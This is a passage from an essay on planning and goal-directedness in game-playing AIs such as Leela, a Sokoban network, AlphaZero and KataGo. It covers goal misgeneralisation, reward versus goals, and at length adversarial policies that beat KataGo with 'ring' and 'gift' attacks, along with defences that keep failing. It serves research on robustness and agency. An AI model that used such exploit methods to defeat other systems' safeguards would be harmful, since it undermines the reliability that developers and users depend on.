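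These results make it harder to call the network's choice in a forgotten puzzle goal-directed, because nothing seems to have selected that move for its outcome. Training selected a preference for safe play because safe play usually goes with winning. In a forgotten puzzle, that preference acts like a misapplied habit and overrides the network's own look-ahead, which favours a different move.

The network may still choose some moves for their consequences. A person who sees a winning sacrifice but loses their nerve may still want to win, and in the hard puzzles that the network solves, removing the look-ahead often makes the right move much less likely. The results show that look-ahead is one of several influences on the move, and not always the decisive one. The combined system is more plausibly goal-directed. Given enough search, it solves the forgotten puzzles because it tries the sacrifice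 and finds that it leads to a win.

### Planning without a built-in planner

A sceptic can still say that Leela's look-ahead is copied, because the network learned to imitate the results of a search that engineers wrote. Jenner and colleagues note that the version they studied had learned from searches run by an earlier Leela model. To find out whether planning can emerge without this help, researchers have studied networks that use no search during training or play.

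The researchers studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. The network, a 2019 design called DRC, keeps a memory laid out like the board and updates it several times before each action. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a procedure for comparing futures. It learned from rewards alone, yet it outperforms MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that uses tree search, at Sokoban.

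Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's memory of each square to predict which way a box would next leave it and from which direction the player would next enter it. When they drew the predictions on the board as arrows, these usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that had only the picture of the board did far worse, so the probes trained on the network's memory weren't just solving the puzzle themselves.

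In some levels the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, the arrows became a better prediction of what the player would later do. If the network only reacted to features of the board, there would be little reason for its stored route to improve while the board stayed the same.

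To find out whether the routes affect behaviour, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The player normally took the short route. The team then altered the network's memory so that it represented the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. The player took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer the team altered. Random alterations of similar size worked about 30% of the time. Making the player push a box along a longer route was harder and succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts. These experiments show that the arrows influence the player's moves and don't merely accompany a decision made elsewhere.

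The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because it came mostly from watching the arrows change. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, fill much of this gap by working out how a similar network builds a route. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them hold parts of planned paths. A high number on a square in a "right" grid, for instance, means that a box or the player will leave that square to the right. The process goes roughly like this:

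1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small groups of weights extend these pieces a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They continue straight ahead where possible and turn where they can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase a dead end, which lets another route take its place.
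4. If two routes for a box remain, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what the path grids had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 grids. When they erased only 37 path grids, chosen at random, the share still fell by 41.3%, so the number of grids doesn't explain the difference.

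They also used the account to get the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. To do this, they made its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The network is therefore very unlikely to rely on a stored list of familiar layouts, although it needed the stronger weights to keep such long paths stable.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They have good evidence for the reasoning, but whether the network has goals also depends on what its plans aim at.

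The Sokoban results are evidence against the claim that learned planning must be a copy of an engineer's search, but they are weaker evidence about chess. Sokoban has no opponent whose moves must be predicted, and the network's memory matches the board square for square, which makes it easy to store a route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simpler network and in a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in any environment.

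### How much can heuristics explain?

For Leela's hard puzzles and for Sokoban, the experiments make it very hard to defend the simplest version of the heuristics view, which is that a network reacts to features of the current position and represents nothing about later moves.

A looser version of the pattern-recognition view is still possible. Leela's network might have learned many rules about tactics, some of which involve squares that a piece has yet to reach. One rule might cover sacrifices that open a line for a rook, and another might cover checks by a knight. Together, such rules could produce most of what Jenner and colleagues found, and they would explain why Cruz's results vary so much between types of puzzle. Language models provide a precedent. In work that Sandmann and colleagues describe, they seem to do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, although a simple general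 method exists.

Unfamiliar problems would be a better test, because narrow rules should fail on them where a general procedure still works. Cruz suggests trying chess with slightly different rules. The Sokoban network has already passed such tests, including levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appear or disappear during play.

Yet the Sokoban network's method also consists of simple rules, such as "extend this path by one square". Together they amount to planning because each rule works on the result of the last one, the path they build leads to an outcome, and a problem at the end of the path can change the first step. A system can therefore plan by recognising patterns, if it does so in possible futures as well as in the present.

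By that standard, the Sokoban network plans. Leela's network does part of this in difficult tactical positions, where information about a later move affects its choice of the first move. None of the studies shows it following a line to a bad result and then revising its choice, which took two papers to establish for the Sokoban network. For now it is safer to say that Leela's network looks ahead than that it plans, and to credit the planning in its matches mainly to the search.

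## What is the system trying to achieve?

AlphaZero's search compares lines of play by the results it predicts for them, and the reward in its training was also the result of the game. That reward was used only in training, so AlphaZero received none when it beat Stockfish. If the system has a goal while it plays, the goal has to lie in how it picks moves rather than in getting reward.

### Reward and goal

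*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known case for distinguishing reward from goals. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and need not give a system any interest in reward itself. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward signal in the brain. The signal makes the preceding thoughts more likely next time, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the signal mostly strengthens an interest in pizza and friends.

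Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He argues that selecting systems that collect a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward.

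In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods raise or lower the probability of an action according to the reward that followed, without using a model to predict consequences. The self-play stage of the original AlphaGo trained its policy network this way, which doesn't require the network to represent winning.

A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) argues, however, that AlphaZero does optimise for reward, because the value guiding its search is a prediction of the reward. Another contributor adds that a model-free method can produce a network that plans internally, so the training method alone isn't enough to tell us what the trained network does. The Sokoban network supports this point, since it learned from rewards alone to build routes.

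These claims are compatible with Turner's, because he and his critics are mostly describing different systems. For AlphaZero, though, "predicted result" is more accurate than "reward". If an engineer edited the training program after training had ended so that losses earned +1, AlphaZero would still choose the same moves, because its search relies on the network's existing estimates and the rules for scoring a finished game. AlphaZero also never has to choose between the reward and the win, the choice that defines Turner's reward optimiser, because no chess move earns the reward without the win.

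Lecture slides by de Font Reaulx from 2026 describe a similar problem in theories of human motivation, where reward has to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal but should also be something a person tries to achieve. In AlphaZero, the result of the game fills both roles, because the system learns from it in training and predicts it during the search.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, revisited his argument in December 2025. He stands by its main claims but now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. A network like AlphaZero's starts from random weights and takes in only board positions, so it can't learn about reward that way.

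### Goals that fit the training equally well

Turner's red object is imaginary, but researchers have produced the same kind of confusion in a real network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

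This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something that only coincided with the rewarded outcome in training. The CoinRun character could still get past pits, but it used that skill to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common, because going right no longer always earned the reward.

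In Go, winning coincides with having more territory and keeping one's groups alive. Similarly, safe play in chess usually accompanies winning, and the Leela network prefers safe moves. But a network that misses a sacrifice on one move is not necessarily pursuing safety in the way the CoinRun character pursued the end of the level. To tell two possible goals apart, we need positions where they require different moves. Many such positions arise late in a Go game, when playing for a secure win can require different moves from playing for a large one.

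### Winning by half a point

In his video commentaries on AlphaGo's games against itself, Michael Redmond often found the leading side wasting points near the end, though never enough to lose. It might be 2.5 points ahead with twenty moves to go and finish half a point ahead. In *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues describe the same pattern in AlphaGo and its successors. They attribute it to the programs maximising the probability of winning without any knowledge of the score.

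Suppose move X gives an average lead of 20 points and a 95% chance of winning, while move Y gives an average lead of half a point and a 97% chance. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning picks Y. If the program also adds 0.002 to a move's score for each point of expected lead, X scores 0.95 + 0.040 = 0.990 and Y scores 0.97 + 0.001 = 0.971, so it picks X.

In this example, Y gives up nearly 20 points for a little more safety. Human professionals make similar trades when they are ahead. But AlphaGo also gave up points without making its win any safer. Once every sensible move wins, all of them have practically the same value, so the search does not favor one that keeps an extra point. The choice then depends on the priors and on tiny errors in the estimates.

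AlphaGo wasted points, as a program selecting for victory would but one selecting for the largest margin would not. Those wasted points are better evidence about its aim than move 37, which either kind of program might have played.

Morandin and colleagues explain that if the program were trained to maximise its margin instead, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of +0.4. Another wins by 60 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +4. A program that maximised the average margin would choose the second move, which loses 80% of the time.

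Their own program, SAI, keeps winning as the target but learns how the chance of winning would change if a player had extra points. It uses the formula

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

where α is the player's expected lead, x is an imaginary bonus, and β is higher when the result is more settled. With α = 10, β = 0.5 and no bonus, the chance is 99.3%. A careless move that costs two points lowers it only to 98.2%, a difference that errors in the estimates could easily hide. If the program imagines a penalty of 10 points, the same move lowers the chance from 50% to 27%. SAI averages over a range of such penalties when it is ahead, which gives it a reason to keep its points. Morandin and colleagues tested the idea on a board of 7 by 7 lines.

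### How KataGo counts points

KataGo's search adds a score term directly. As Wu describes it, the program maximises the predicted result, counted as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus

c · (2/π) · arctan((m − m₀) / b)

Here m is the final margin in points, m₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, and b is the width of the board. The number c sets how much points matter. It was 0.5 at the start of KataGo's main training run in 2019 and 0.4 after the first two days.

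The arctangent rises steadily near zero and flattens out further away, so a few likely extra points matter, while an unlikely rout adds little. With c at 0.4, the term stays between −0.4 and +0.4, compared with a difference of 2 between a win and a loss. Because m₀ changes with each new search, a player 30 points ahead still gains by extending the lead to 31, and a player 30 points behind gains by cutting the deficit to 29.

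On this scale, the winning chances of moves X and Y are worth 0.90 and 0.94. If the network predicts a lead of 10 points when the search begins, the score term adds about 0.12 to X and subtracts about 0.12 from Y, so X ranks higher, with a total of 1.02 against 0.82. This calculation treats each margin as certain, whereas KataGo averages over a range of possible scores, which usually makes the score term a little weaker. Near the predicted score, gaining one point counts as much as raising the chance of winning by up to about two thirds of a percentage point.

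KataGo's documentation describes it as a program that "cares about maximizing score". Its search does trade some chance of winning for points, at a rate Wu chose to make the program more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. Anyone can change that rate in the search without changing the network's weights, though the network's priors would still reflect games played at the old rate. So the balance between winning and points belongs mainly to the combined system of network and search, because the frozen network predicts both without weighing one against the other.

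### AlphaGo after move 78

A program that chooses moves only to win has a different problem when it is losing. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge at move 78 with a mistake. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and only realised its error at move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) also gives his clarification that he meant only the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87".

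AlphaGo then played several moves that made no sense to strong players. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that an opponent could easily refute. Each lost points or at least gave up a future opportunity.

Desperation alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's threats. Mile Gu, an academic quoted by 9to5Google, suggested that when all the reasonable moves have a low chance of winning, the program gambles on moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds exactly the right reply. That is sensible when the right reply is hard to see, but the replies to AlphaGo's threats were obvious.

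Kierulf blames the way the search averages its estimates. Suppose a quiet move has an average value of −0.89. A threat leaves AlphaGo at −0.90 if Lee answers it, but at +1 if he plays elsewhere. If the search spends 1% of its visits after the threat on replies elsewhere, the threat's average is 0.99 × (−0.90) + 0.01 × 1, or about −0.88. The threat then scores slightly better than the quiet move, although any competent player would answer it. In a close game, wasting a threat would usually lower a move's value by more than this error raises it, so the error would seldom decide the move.

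Kierulf reasoned from AlphaGo's published design and didn't have its search records, so his explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If he is right, AlphaGo's strange moves are consistent with selecting for winning, because it was still choosing the moves with the highest estimated chance of winning, but those estimates gave weight to replies Lee would never have played.

His own program, SmartGo, avoids such moves by adjusting the komi, the points White receives for moving second. When SmartGo is behind, it calculates as if the komi gave it a good chance of winning, and so it keeps playing sensible moves. If the opponent later makes a mistake, SmartGo may win under the actual komi.

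### What kind of opponent does the search assume?

The 70% at move 79 was really an estimate of AlphaGo's chances if two copies of it had played on from that position, not of its chances against Lee. Silver and colleagues explain that the value network learned from self-play. KataGo's value output did too, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, so its estimates also assume a copy of the program on each side. The search uses the same network when it considers the opponent's replies.

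This assumption causes trouble in handicap games, where the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. Between equal players, White would almost certainly lose, so all of White's moves look nearly hopeless and the program has little basis for choosing between them.

Wu changed KataGo's training to deal with this. In *KataGo new run*, Wu, posting as lightvector (2020), describes a small number of training games in which one side searched more deeply but began at a disadvantage. The network received an extra input indicating which side was which. The side with the deeper search learned to complicate the game, while its opponent learned to keep things simple.

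The new network still tended to play the early 3-3 invasion in even games, but when it gave a large handicap, it no longer began by invading all four corners. Wu guessed that the invasion settles a corner too quickly and makes the game too easy for a weaker player.

He describes the difference as a change of goal, but it seems more natural to call it a change in the assumed opponent. White still chooses moves to win and to gain points, but now estimates its chances as if Black searched less deeply. An observer trying to infer KataGo's aim from its behaviour might see it stop invading corners and conclude that it had come to value influence more than territory, when only the assumption about Black had changed.

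The change is also modest. The same network plays both sides in these games, so if a trick works too well for the stronger side, the weaker side soon learns to avoid it. The network learns general ways to exploit a deeper search, but it doesn't model the mistakes that humans in particular make. Wu has said that KataGo still plays too "honestly" against weaker people. Opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo are a separate problem.

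### KataGo against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points, so KataGo began every game well behind. He had five hours per game, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

Shin lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning briefly passed 99%. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he made a critical error in the lower-right corner and later resigned. In the second game KataGo steadily reduced his lead, but Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Shin cut a large white group in two at move 102 and held on to win by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, and The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

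Shin said afterwards that the program's weakness was being too perfect: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." People saw nearly the opposite from AlphaGo after move 78. KataGo's score term would help to explain why the program doesn't take such risks.

Suppose White is expected to lose by 15 points and has two options. A gamble wins by 5 points 5% of the time and otherwise loses by 40. A steady move wins by half a point 3% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning takes the gamble. With c at 0.4, KataGo's formula gives the gamble about −1.11 and the steady move about −0.87, so KataGo plays the steady move even though that move is slightly less likely to win.

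This reading rests on thin evidence from three games and one player's impression. KataGo's settings also matter. In the forum thread *KataGo: How many stones?*, Wu explains that the program plays more aggressively when it gives handicap stones, to keep the game complex. The press reports don't mention whether the organisers used that feature, or how much weight the search gave to points.

Patience was not necessarily a mistake, either. In the first game, KataGo recovered from a nearly lost position by playing steadily until Shin erred. Steady play from behind also relies on the opponent's errors, and it can work well against a human who has to concentrate for hours.

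### What if checkmate became a loss?

So far, the programs' behaviour fits the aims one would expect from their search formulas. A stricter test is to change the value of an outcome and see whether the behaviour changes too. Animal psychologists call this outcome devaluation, and Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues made it a standard test of whether an animal acts for a goal.

In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, they gave some of the rats the food with a drug that made them ill. When these rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than the others did. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new worth. Adams later found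 that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the food had been paired with illness, which psychologists regard as habit.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a similar contrast between two networks. Both learn to choose the left of two options because it is rewarded. Training then stops, and the reward moves to the right option. A network that takes no input keeps choosing left. A network that has a memory and takes in its recent rewards chooses left a few times, gets no reward and switches to the right, although its weights haven't changed. It needs those few failures before it switches, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less without first failing. But if another input showed which option was now rewarded, a suitably trained network could switch immediately.

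For AlphaZero, the equivalent would be a new rule that a player who gives checkmate loses. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, so the following is derived from AlphaZero's design.

The frozen network on its own would fail completely because its input could not represent the new rule. It would give every move the same probability as before and lose by checkmating its opponent. In this respect it resembles the overtrained rats.

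The network combined with its search would do better if the programmers changed the rule the search uses to score finished games. The search would then score a move that gives immediate checkmate as −1 on the first visit and soon stop exploring it. The same would happen a few moves earlier if the search reached the mate. But wherever the search stops before the end of the game, it relies on the value network, which still rates positions by the old rules.

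The search might make 1,000 visits beneath an attacking move, of which 50 reach a checkmate, now worth −1, and 950 stop at positions the value network rates at +0.9. The average is still about +0.8, far above a quiet move at +0.3, so AlphaZero would attack the enemy king as before but then avoid giving checkmate. A deeper search would reveal the problem sooner, and in a game small enough to search completely, AlphaZero would play correctly from the first move.

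How strongly the combined system responds to the new outcome therefore depends on how close the game is to ending. Its behavior is more than habit, because the result of a finished game affects its choice without retraining, but it falls short of the immediate change one would expect from a human player. The training process could adapt fully by playing millions of new games, but devaluation tests don't allow such relearning.

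KataGo passes an easier version of the test. Its network takes the komi as an input, so the condition for winning can change from one game to the next. If Black is 10 points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 7 but loses with a komi of 13, and KataGo's estimates change accordingly with the same weights. This works because Wu varied the komi during training, usually by a point or so around 7 and in 5% of games much more widely. A rule that the player with fewer points wins would fall outside the network's training.

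DeepMind has tried AlphaZero on altered chess rules, but not in a way that tests for devaluation. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for each of nine variants. One variant made stalemate a win for the side that forced it. Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check, is normally a draw. The network for that variant learned the value of stalemate from games played under the new rule.

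A devaluation test would instead take the network trained on ordinary chess, add the stalemate rule only to its search, and play it against the network trained on that rule. If the derivation above is right, the ordinary network would force a stalemate that was a few moves away. But in many endings with a king and pawn against a lone king, it would keep evaluating won positions as draws until the stalemate came within reach of its search.

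## What do defeats by weak players reveal?

An AlphaZero trained on ordinary chess would misjudge the altered stalemate endings because the rules had changed, but KataGo makes errors at least as large under the rules it trained on. An opponent that loses to beginners can cause these errors in almost every game.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo searches for moves as if its opponent were a copy of itself. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, whose search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, from early, weak versions up to the strongest one with a large search. It learned only from its own moves. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

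Their first adversary had exploited a technicality. Playing without search, KataGo would pass while a few hopeless enemy stones were still in its territory, and under the computer rules in use, that territory then didn't count. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points one move before the program lost by 86. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

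The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Yet a novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and earned roughly a beginner's rank. In these games, its search still predicted moves as if it were playing KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

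### A ring of stones

In one typical game, KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary then built a small square of four white stones that any player would consider dead, meaning Black could capture them whenever necessary. Elsewhere it played near the edges and left KataGo the centre.

From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the black stones that enclosed its own dead stones. These black stones came to form a ring, with white stones inside and outside it. As with any surrounded group, Black could save the ring only by making two eyes, breaking out or capturing some of the stones around it. This was possible until White's move 189. The team's expert thought that even a player with a few months' experience might have found the right move. KataGo missed it and lost the ring. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning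 typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, offers an explanation that he admits is oversimplified. To judge a group, the network seems to start somewhere on it and follow the stones in every direction, counting liberties and eyes until the stones run out. If the group forms a ring, the stones never run out, so the network counts the same liberties several times.

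Suppose Black's ring has four liberties and the white group it is racing to capture has six. Black will run out of liberties first and lose the race. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets eight, and Black seems to be winning comfortably. Wu thinks this way of counting works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so self-play did little to train the network to use a harder one.

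Wang and colleagues' experiments support part of this explanation. They took positions containing a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones. This didn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and it changed the score by no more than a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A few sets of activations in the network's 26th layer also changed sharply, and the same sets changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions. The ring therefore causes the error, but these results don't show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes.

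### Why more search doesn't cure it

KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games to the adversary when it ran one million simulations per move, and it lost 72% of another 50 at ten million. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

Averaging many evaluations cancels out the network's errors only when some are too high and others too low. Here, most of the positions the search examines contain the same ring, so the network makes the same mistake repeatedly and the average is wrong too. The search detects the danger only when it reaches positions close enough to the capture for the network to recognise it.

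A bigger search does find a winning move more often. The researchers chose ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 simulations, had played the move that lost its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries that trained against larger searches learned to set the trap earlier. The decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games against a smaller search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

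### The method works for people and against other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He builds a small group, lets the program surround it, loosely surrounds the program's ring of stones in turn, and makes the capture certain before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

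He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. He also won when he gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Shin Jin-seo, by comparison, needed a two-stone head start to win his 2026 match against KataGo.

Without retraining, the adversary beat two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. Wang points out that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250, but this adversary loses to weak amateurs like himself. People have since used the method against several other programs, including FineArt, a strong program made by Tencent.

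### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring under attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

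In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | KataGo-style search, simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
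| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two, apparently expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article about the project from the research institute FAR AI, calls the gift inexplicable. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

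For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at the largest search tested. The researchers also trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so this defence did make KataGo harder to beat.

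For the third defence, the researchers tested whether the type of network was at fault. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer and so might have difficulty recognising a large ring as a whole. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It played at roughly the level of top professionals, yet the original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn about rings.

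In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter wondered whether the new attacks worked by placing the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Wu replied that most of them were still ring attacks. Rings can differ in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in the state of the stones inside, so the number of combinations is enormous. Once an adversary has found a ring that works, it gains nothing by searching for others, so KataGo learns to handle only the rings it has encountered, and the next adversary finds a different one.

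### The position in 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a more promising design, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The design cut the error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07 and an adversary's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. The estimates of the adversary's chances come from positions in 24 recorded games. Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against old attacks, so these estimates don't show how well the design would withstand an adversary trained to beat it.

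KataGo's official release notes, *Releases* (2026), announce no fix for circular groups up to May 2026. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists these groups among the things Go programs struggle with, but it predates the much stronger transformer networks that KataGo's developers released around August. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* promises that the new networks will misread complicated fights less often. It doesn't mention circular groups, however, and AI Sensei sells analysis based on these networks.

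Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new transformer networks. They may be harder to beat, but the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a good reason not to assume the change of design has solved the problem.

### Do chess engines have similar weaknesses?

Chess engines have long misjudged fortresses, positions in which the side with less material can keep the enemy out indefinitely. A person can often see that there is no way in, but an engine may report a winning advantage for dozens of moves because its evaluation counts the extra material and its search never goes deep enough for the lack of progress to matter.

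Human players have exploited weaknesses in chess engines. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in an online blitz game of more than 250 moves by locking the pawns so that neither side could make progress. Rybka calculated that it was ahead and eventually opened the position to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, then lost. The neural network in Leela, another chess engine, also rejects some winning sacrifices that its earlier layers favour, though search usually corrects the error.

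There seems to be no published method that lets an amateur reliably beat a top chess engine today. Conventional engines examine far more positions than KataGo, and a blunder in chess often loses material within a few moves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Does KataGo know what a living group is?

Perhaps KataGo has no concept of a living group, only a method of counting that usually gives the right answer. Tseng and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that the best Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. Their best evidence is that KataGo generalises poorly. It can learn to defend one kind of ring and then lose to another. A person finds the various rings about equally easy to defend, because the shape of the stones inside makes little difference.

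But someone can have a concept and still apply it badly. A child who counts the horses on a turning carousel without noting where they began will count too many, yet may know what a number is. KataGo judges ordinary groups better than any human, but if Wu is right, it makes much the same mistake as the child. Once shown the problem, though, the child can count correctly on any carousel, whereas KataGo has needed new examples for each kind of ring.

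KataGo could also have a goal and a false belief, like a human player who wants to win but wrongly thinks a group is safe. Its behaviour fits this description well. A player who was 99% sure of winning might reasonably ignore the ring and play elsewhere. When a larger search corrects the estimate, KataGo usually plays the saving move, though its weights and its rule for choosing moves are unchanged. If its moves had nothing to do with winning, better information about which moves win would not improve them so consistently.

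This supports the false-belief reading for the combined system, whether or not KataGo has a proper concept of a living group. The support is much weaker for the frozen network, which lost all 1,000 games it played without search. Its policy output determines the move without using its value output, so there is less reason to say that a mistaken estimate caused the wrong move.

Activation patching could help settle whether the network has a general way of judging groups or a collection of separate rules. Researchers could replace the unusual activations in layer 26 with those from a nearly identical board without a ring. If the same replacement corrected the network's judgment of rings of every size and kind, the network would probably have a general method that the ring disrupts. If each kind needed a different correction, the network's judgment would look more like a collection of separate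 rules. Wang and colleagues suggest these activations as a target for intervention, but there seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

Win rates can't replace such a test. An early version of KataGo often survived the attacks because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring.

### Does agency require robustness?

A sceptic could argue that a player who was really trying to win would not keep ignoring a threat that a beginner can see. KataGo does keep ignoring such a threat, so on this view its usual success must come from habits that suit normal games.

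People make stable errors too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after you measure them. We don't infer from this that people have no goals. The test was also unfair to KataGo, since no human opponent can train against a frozen copy of the person they are going to play. This only partly excuses KataGo's losses, because Pelrine needed no such training once he had seen the method.

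A better reply for the sceptic is that people can work around their illusions. Someone who has measured the lines can trust the ruler, and a Go player who loses a ring of stones will watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can lose the same way fourteen times. But learning from past failures makes an agent more capable; it isn't necessary for agency. People with severe amnesia can't carry a lesson from one day to the next, yet they still put the kettle on because they want tea.

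A system must still be somewhat robust to count as pursuing a goal. If every closed road stopped the driver on the way to the airport, we would have little reason to say the driver was trying to get there. With search, KataGo overcomes almost everything human opponents try, but it fails in a narrow family of positions that rarely arise unless someone sets them up. That is a serious gap in its understanding of Go, but weak evidence that the network and search together aren't trying to win.

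## Does a game player meet philosophers' conditions for agency?

KataGo's network and search may well be trying to win, even though an amateur can beat them. Some philosophers think trying to win is enough to make something an agent, while others think no game-playing program is close to being one. Chess computers have been a standard example in this dispute for more than fifty years, so a few of the philosophers discussed below have said themselves whether such programs qualify.

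### The intentional stance

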